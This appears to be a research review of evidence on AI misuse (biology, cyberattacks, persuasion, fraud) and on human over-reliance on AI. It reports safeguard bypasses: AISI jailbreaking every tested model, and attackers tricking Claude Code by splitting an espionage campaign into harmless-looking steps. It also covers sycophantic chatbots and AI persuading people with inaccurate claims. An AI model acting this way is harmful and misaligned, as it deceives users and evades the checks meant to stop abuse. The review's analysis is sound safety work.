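The team later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance that the effect was positive. The team chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. But some other results also suggest that AI helped. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Among those who learned to grow cells, the people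 with AI did so about six days sooner.

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that there was probably no large effect but perhaps a modest one. This seems right if "large" means more than about two and a half times. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped pay for the trial, and its members benefit from a reassuring result. However, the team registered its main measure of success in advance, and the funders had no authority over the design.

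Whether the result still holds depends on why AI helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by watching and doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot, which fits this explanation. If a lack of this skill were the only obstacle, better models would make little difference.

But Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the chatbots would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, analysed the participants' chats and found that such errors were frequent, while 2026 models gave more accurate advice. A repeat of the trial with those models might therefore find more uplift, or it might find the same, because novices may still ask a more accurate model the wrong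 questions. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Earlier hands-on studies, including a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had ten participants at most.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is weak protection against misuse because the simplest route requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. Among participants without AI, 55% learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers running it had expected. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence, so something harder than the basic skills stopped them.

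Novices seem to gain much more from AI when they only have to write a plan. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked non-experts to write instructions for an experiment with viruses. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those with AI had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. This is a far larger effect than Hong's team found. The report covers models released up to October 2025, many of them from about the same generation as those in the trial, so the difference probably comes mostly from the task, since writing a plan is easier than carrying it out.

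AISI also reports that in its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But in the Massachusetts trial, heavier users did no better at growing cells. The link in AISI's studies may not be causal, since keen participants probably ask more questions and work harder.

Even a person with a good plan and laboratory skills would face other obstacles. The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Suppliers can screen orders for dangerous materials, and AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but this can take considerable effort. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of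 another model released six months later. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND, an American research organisation, recommends combining restricted access and screening with detection and deterrence because no single safeguard is sufficient.

The biology experiments therefore give only weak support for ranking misuse first. The AI company leaders who told Axios that they worry most about an engineered pathogen can cite the severity of an attack and how quickly models are improving, but no trial has clearly shown that AI enables novices to do the laboratory work. However, the Massachusetts trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who need less help and would notice more of a chatbot's mistakes.

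### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so a model can do much more of the work itself. To measure how much, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The table also includes the results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a month later.

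| Model | Reported | Attempts that finished all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |

The rise from three to six could be due to chance, with only ten attempts each. But the newer version also finished a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 completed nearly all 32 steps on average.

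The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-protected real one. Nobody defends it, no security software interferes, and the attack begins with the intruder already inside. The model is also not penalised for setting off an alarm, whereas a real company's security team might notice a careless intruder after a few steps and disconnect the machine. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. Many real organisations may have such networks, including the small water and power operators that worried cyber specialists in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey.

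In a randomised trial with older models, people gained much less from AI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested 157 people for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI while attempting three simulated attacks. The differences in completion rates between the two groups were mostly not statistically significant. Nearly everybody failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so the results on those attacks can't show much about whether AI helped.

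On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. It helped novices most with the first questions, so it may have been more useful for starting than for finishing. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of those with AI received a refusal, and 40% of those refused needed at least three more attempts to get an answer.

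The trial ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its results offer little reassurance about newer models. If a model can complete an attack on its own, the user needs less skill, so it matters more who has access to the model. Companies can monitor and ban the users of a closed model, but not those of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would match the first version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. Cost is unlikely to hold attackers back,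 since a full-length attempt at the simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model tested, and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

These results are good evidence for ranking misuse near the top, and they fit both expert panels' concern about cyberattacks. The case for ranking it first is less certain because defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. A simulation without defenders can't show which side gains more, and AISI is now building simulations that include defenders. The results also support worry about loss of control, since a model that can take over a network when told to could do the same damage without instructions.

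### Persuasion

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were most concerned about two scenarios, the spread of false information and the manipulation of public opinion. Both would be more dangerous if AI could persuade people better than skilled humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. AISI funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

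In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat and then rated it again. The team randomly paired them with either an AI model or a person, without telling them which, and that partner tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

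The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost to the AI, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against it and see what it would have written in their place.

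| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

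AI changed opinions by about 13 points. All five of its leads were far too large to be due to chance, and no individual debater or online worker had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with messages of 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team made AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

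Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This may be the most worrying result for misuse, because it means that someone who uses an AI system to lie is at no disadvantage to someone who tells the truth.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They first chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence, so AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. AI's lead of about 15 pence is much more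 certain, with an interval from 11 to 18 pence.

The contest suited AI in some ways. Canvassers usually talk to people face to face, but here they had to type. The team disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-generated text, but this also prevented people from pasting in answers they had prepared. AI's lead might be smaller in a spoken conversation, or when the human persuader is a friend.

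Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the team asked the participants for their opinions again. Among the 2,782 who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When participants got another chance to donate, about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the team found no lasting effect from either AI or the canvassers.

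The fading matters more for propaganda than for fraud. A political campaign would have to keep talking to voters until election day, though AI makes repeated conversations cheap. A swindler needs to persuade a victim only once, before they have time to reconsider. But people may guard their savings more carefully than a £1 bonus they have just received, so the donation experiment can't show how well AI would do at fraud.

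The persuasion experiments support concern about misuse more directly than the biology trial does, because AI was clearly more persuasive than skilled people. They don't show that manipulation would cause more harm than other risks. The team paid people to take part, whereas a voter or a fraudster's target can ignore the message, and online platforms can block automated accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. If so, the greater danger may be that AI can hold millions of conversations at once, even if it argues no better than a good canvasser.

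## Experiments on over-reliance

Over-reliance is easier to study than misuse, where volunteers had to play the attacker, because researchers can give people ordinary work and then make the AI system give wrong advice or take the system away. In most of the trials below, people followed bad advice too often or did worse on their own afterwards. The evidence is much stronger for effects within an hour than for effects over years.

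### How researchers measure over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines them. In a task with many cases, researchers can express both as percentages. Suppose a user receives AI advice on 100 cases:

| | AI is right (80 cases) | AI is wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts the advice | 76 | 15 |
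| User rejects the advice | 4 | 5 |

Under-reliance is 5% (4 of 80) and over-reliance is 75% (15 of 20). The user agrees with the AI in 91 of 100 cases, but that figure means little by itself, because the user should agree in most cases with a system that is right 80% of the time.

People can over-rely heavily with almost no loss of average accuracy. If each case has one correct answer, the user is right in the 76 cases where they accepted a correct answer and in at most five others, for a total of no more than 81. Somebody who accepted every answer without reading it would get 80 right, with an over-reliance of 100%. The harm depends on how serious the accepted errors are.

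*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure. It counts over-reliance only when a person first answers correctly and then switches to the AI's wrong answer, which leaves out mistakes the person would have made anyway. If the user in the example had first answered ten of the 20 cases correctly and then switched to the AI's answer in five of those ten, over-reliance would be 50% instead of 75%.

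*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that other researchers record how often people change their answer to match the advice, or how far they move towards it. For example, a person who first guesses 100, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway. Neither measure shows whether people followed good advice or bad. Because experiments use so many definitions, their percentages can rarely be compared.

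### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Researchers randomly gave half the physicians the model's unaltered recommendations and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

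Both groups received the same advice in the other three cases. If they scored equally on those, the gap on the three faulty cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the gap may have been larger among physicians who read the faulty advice.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice left the physicians worse off than no advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals made that comparison. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided, while correct advice made them far more likely to decide accurately.

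Experience only partly protects doctors from over-reliance on AI. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what appeared to be a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, another review, inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The product did not exist, and a real one that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably lose doctors' trust fairly quickly.

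Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than a system's own. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports real errors from a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those the pathologist adopted its error and became less accurate. Those 12 are 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of the cases in which the AI was wrong. The overall rate was low more because the AI was almost 98% accurate than because the pathologists were vigilant.

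*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) also studied a system's own mistakes. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then with an AI assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the assistant's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

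The citations made both good and bad advice more persuasive. When the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the assistant's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it. The researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been harder. Still, the difference is large enough to cast doubt on linking every answer to a source, a common remedy for unreliable chatbots.

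Doctors can also make mistakes by ignoring good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. The physicians would probably have scored higher if they had accepted more of its advice. Warning people to distrust AI could therefore make them less likely to follow bad advice but more likely to reject good advice.

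It is less clear how often doctors defer to AI in real consultations. In the trial behind *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a computer program could hardly distinguish physicians' notes in the chatbot groups from notes in the group without a chatbot. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot. But the notes would look just as similar if the chatbot mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway.

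### What people learn when AI does the work

Accepting a wrong answer from an AI does immediate harm, but even a correct answer can do harm if the person needed the practice. Researchers test for this second harm by taking the AI away.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which high-school students used two versions of GPT-4 for mathematics. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and GPT Tutor had instructions designed to protect learning. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions.

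During practice, GPT Base improved students' performance by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. Once they lost access, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than students who had never had AI, according to the working-paper abstract reproduced in Downes's *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT Tutor's guardrails largely prevented this loss. But its users' lead almost disappeared when they worked alone, so they learned about as much as they would have from ordinary practice.

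Adults who learn on the job can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower. The paper reports this gap as 17%, though it is closer to 15% of the available points. The AI group was also not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant.

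The researchers watched screen recordings to find out how people in the AI group had used it:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
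| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

With two to seven people in each row, the exact scores mean little. People also chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. The pattern is still plausible, because the people who scored well had to think about the code. The gap between the main groups was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had met more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone.

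Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so the company had little to gain from this result. Participants' behavior in the study's pilots may be just as informative. In the first pilot, about 35% of the group that was supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Explicit warnings reduced this only to about 25% in the second, and the researchers moved to another recruitment platform.

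Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether AI also makes people give up sooner. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In each, one group could use an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first problems, then lost it without warning. Everyone did the last three problems alone and could skip any of them. Wrong answers were not penalised, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign of low persistence.

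| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the effect. The team excluded people who could not solve at least three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the assistant's answers. The second experiment screened people with a test they took without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Both effects appeared again in the reading experiment, which had a smaller sample. Overall, there is good evidence that people solve fewer problems and weaker evidence that they give up sooner.

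In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 77% for the control group, who had practised without help. Like the programmers, participants chose how to use the assistant, so existing differences between them may explain some of the gap.

In a better-known study, "Your Brain on ChatGPT" (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and many of its members could not quote from the essay they had just written. Headline writers treated these results as proof that chatbots damage thinking.

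Liu and colleagues list the study among those with small samples, and only 18 people returned for the best test of a lasting effect, the session in which the groups swapped tools. Weaker activity during a task also doesn't show harm, since people who hand over part of a job think less about it. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, compares the structure of Shen and Tamkin's experiment to that of the MIT study and questions whether such papers prove that AI makes people "slower and dumber". That wording is too strong for Shen and Tamkin's paper, which found no slowdown and used a quiz to measure how much people had learned about one library, not their intelligence.

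### Whether people notice

People who can tell when AI helps them can adjust how much they rely on it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The study randomly allowed or barred AI use for each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the developers estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

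The slowdown probably no longer holds. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged some developers from taking part.

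The follow-up therefore weakens the claim that AI slows experts down, but not the finding that they misjudged its effect. METR still warns that developers' estimates of their own speed can be quite unreliable.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, interprets developers' reluctance to work without AI as a sign of how reliant they have become. It could equally be a sensible preference. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If the AI's work is sound, refusing to spend the extra 18 hours is not over-reliance. METR's trial did not measure whether the developers trusted AI more than its accuracy justified.

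People in the learning trials varied in how accurately they judged their own learning. Students in the Turkish school who used AI, even the high achievers, overestimated what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*. But the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's AI group correctly reported learning less than the others did.

### Emotional dependence

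Researchers measure emotional dependence by asking people how they feel and behave, because they cannot score it against a correct answer. In 2025 Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, published a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned each person to a text chatbot or one of two voice versions, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

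That result is a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but let people decide how long to use it, and lonely people may well talk to a chatbot more. Everybody had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one. Voice versions at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

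The evidence that flattery affects people's judgement is firmer. "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence" (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot sided with them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. These are intentions from a single session, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised or used the chatbot again. It is still worrying that people preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to repair a relationship, because a company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings would tend to make it more flattering.

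### What reduces over-reliance

One remedy is to make people answer before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Answering first also doesn't always prevent over-reliance. The dermatology physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues always answered first, but when they were right and the assistant was wrong, they still gave up their answer about 35% of the time.

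Explaining AI advice has often failed to prevent over-reliance. *AI Consilium* recounts a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice did not remove the effect. An explanation gives people something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer look well founded.

Showing the uncertainty of the advice looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half also saw the model's typical accuracy, and a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the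 general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light.

Three other AI models produced the traffic light, so the physicians may have partly replaced trust in one model with trust in several. This would work as long as the models make different mistakes. If they all learned the same error from the same textbooks, the light would be green for a wrong answer.

For learning, the best-supported remedy is a tutor that does not give the solution. Working this way is slower, but the delay in Shen and Tamkin's experiment was modest. Programmers who asked only about concepts took about two and a half minutes longer on average than those who let AI write everything, and scored 65% instead of 39%. People under pressure to finish may not accept even that delay. Liu and colleagues doubt that tutoring modes will solve the problem, because the ordinary version that gives the answer is always available.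 A school can choose which version its pupils use in class, but it has much less control over what they use for homework.

### What short trials cannot show

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours. Liu and colleagues tested people right after removing the AI and acknowledge that the effect might be gone the next day. It might also build up with daily use. They cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which doing coursework with AI had a lasting negative effect on undergraduates' performance, so at least some of the loss can persist after the session. Clinical records cover doctors' work over months, but without random assignment, researchers can't easily separate the effect of AI from other changes at the hospital.

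A long randomised trial would need a group that goes without AI for months, which is becoming hard to find. Many of METR's developers were unwilling to do half of their tasks without it, and many of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's pilots secretly used it in a session of about an hour. Researchers could instead give everyone AI and compare a tutoring version with an ordinary one. They would learn which version does less harm, but not how much harm AI does compared with having none.

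Even a permanent loss of skill may not matter much. The learning trials measure the loss by taking the AI away, which seldom happens at work. A programmer who forgets a library's commands can look them up or ask an assistant. Liu and colleagues answer that some skills are needed to learn others, so a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. That is a good reason to protect children's practice, but a weaker reason to protect practice for adults who have already learned the basics.

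For adults, the skill most worth keeping is the ability to notice when AI is wrong. The medical trials show that even trained physicians often fail to notice, and the programmers who learned with AI did worst at finding errors. None of the trials tested whether people catch faulty advice after months of working with AI. If long-term users caught fewer errors than people who had learned the work by hand, over-reliance would make its own consequences worse. But if they caught more because they knew the system's typical mistakes, the help would be worth losing some skills.

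## Harm recorded in actual use

To learn how often people misuse AI or rely on it too much in ordinary life, researchers need records of actual use, such as news reports, complaints to the police, hospital data and chat logs, because hour-long experiments can't show this. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared one such record with the risks that AI developers and researchers describe. Malicious use accounted for more than 22% of the recorded incidents, while over-reliance and loss of human agency together accounted for only 2%. The figure for malicious use is fairly easy to believe because other records also contain a great deal of misuse, but the 2% figure depends heavily on which harms reach the news.

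### What developers and researchers expect, and what the news records

The developers' risks come from model cards, where developers describe what a model is for and where it fails. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had 461,181 cards in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections were blank templates. The remaining cards mentioned risks 37,401 times. The researchers' risks come from an earlier edition of the MIT list behind the Delphi study, which had 967 entries from 43 frameworks.

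The team used the AI Incident Database for harms that had already happened. Contributors send in news reports, and volunteer editors check them and group those about the same event. In January 2025 the database held 869 incidents, drawn from 4,406 reports.

The team then compared all three sources using the same seven categories. MIT's researchers had sorted their own entries by hand. GPT-4o classified each of the developers' risks and each incident three times, and the team kept any category that came up at least twice.

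| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | – | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | – | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

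(The first two categories must make up about 40% of the researchers' entries between them.)

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups of experts tend to overlook malicious use. For developers, the gap is large enough to support this conclusion. Their oversight is understandable, since people who publish a model for anyone to download know its bugs much better than they know its future users. One card for a video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which few readers would take as a warning about fraud.

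However, the developers' column includes every copy of a risk section, and about 96% of the sections were exact copies of others. A warning on one popular model can therefore count hundreds of times if other developers adapt the model and keep its model card.

The case against researchers is much weaker, because a difference of five points could come largely from how the entries and incidents were sorted. When the team tested GPT-4o on MIT's entries, it put 32 of them, about 3% of the list, under malicious use when people had placed them elsewhere. If GPT-4o did the same with a similar share of the incidents, most of the gap might disappear. An entry in a framework also doesn't measure concern, since an author would list fraud once whether terrified of it or mildly worried. In the UCL survey, researchers named malicious use more often than anything else.

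About 17 incidents (2%) involved over-reliance and loss of agency. Fewer than 1% involved an AI system pursuing its own goals, but the team copied the database in January 2025, well before the agent break-outs of 2026.

### Fraud

Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI for 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion for 2022, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Although ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the doubling does not establish that AI caused the increase. The total covers all kinds of online crime, with and without AI, and it had been growing faster before chatbots became common, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022.

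The 2025 edition of the FBI's cybercrime report is the first to include a section on AI, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2% of all complaints. Losses in those complaints came to $893 million, about 4% of the total.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
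|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Job scams | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | None | 0% |

Investment fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and to make videos in which a celebrity or company head appears to recommend the scheme. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment. Scammers also use voice cloning to imitate a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these "distress" scams.

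People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses, about $112,000 each on average. Older people lose more to online crime in general, perhaps because they have more savings, so these figures don't show that AI is especially good at deceiving them.

The true cost of AI-assisted fraud is probably well above $893 million. CyberScoop (2026) notes that the FBI's figures rely entirely on victims' reports, and that an unknown number of victims never report the crime. Those who do may not know that AI played a part, since someone who spent three months exchanging messages with a fraudster can hardly tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. The FBI sees evidence of this in the difference between the $632 million in AI-related investment losses and the total of more than $8 billion in investment losses. That is weak evidence, because the difference would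 be the same if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

Some complaints may also count as AI-related even though the criminals never used AI. For example, a victim might mention AI because they put money into a fake "AI trading" fund.

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used deepfakes to impersonate the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. That is almost as much as the $30 million lost in all of 2025 by American businesses and others who complained to the FBI about AI-assisted email compromise. There were only 135 of these complaints, so one large theft could nearly double the annual total, and a change from one year to the next will mean very little.

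Financial loss is also a poor measure of some misuse. The FBI's AI-related complaints include 763 about harassment or stalking and 214 about crimes against children, and reported losses for the crimes against children totaled less than $10,000. Rao and colleagues cite a case in which victims would have no financial loss to report: a deepfake in which the American congressman Rob Wittman appeared to promise military support to a Taiwanese party before the 2024 election.

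### What AI companies see of the attackers

Very few of the complaints concerned the cyberattacks that expert panels rank so high. Only 16 of the complaints that mentioned AI involved ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. But a company whose files are locked can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the software. AI companies sometimes can, because the attacker's instructions pass through their systems.

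In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers mostly added AI to old methods to work faster. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to run them.

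Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case. Anthropic believes a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code in September 2025 against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers divided the work into steps that looked harmless and told Claude it was testing a client's defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few decisions. A small number of the attacks succeeded.

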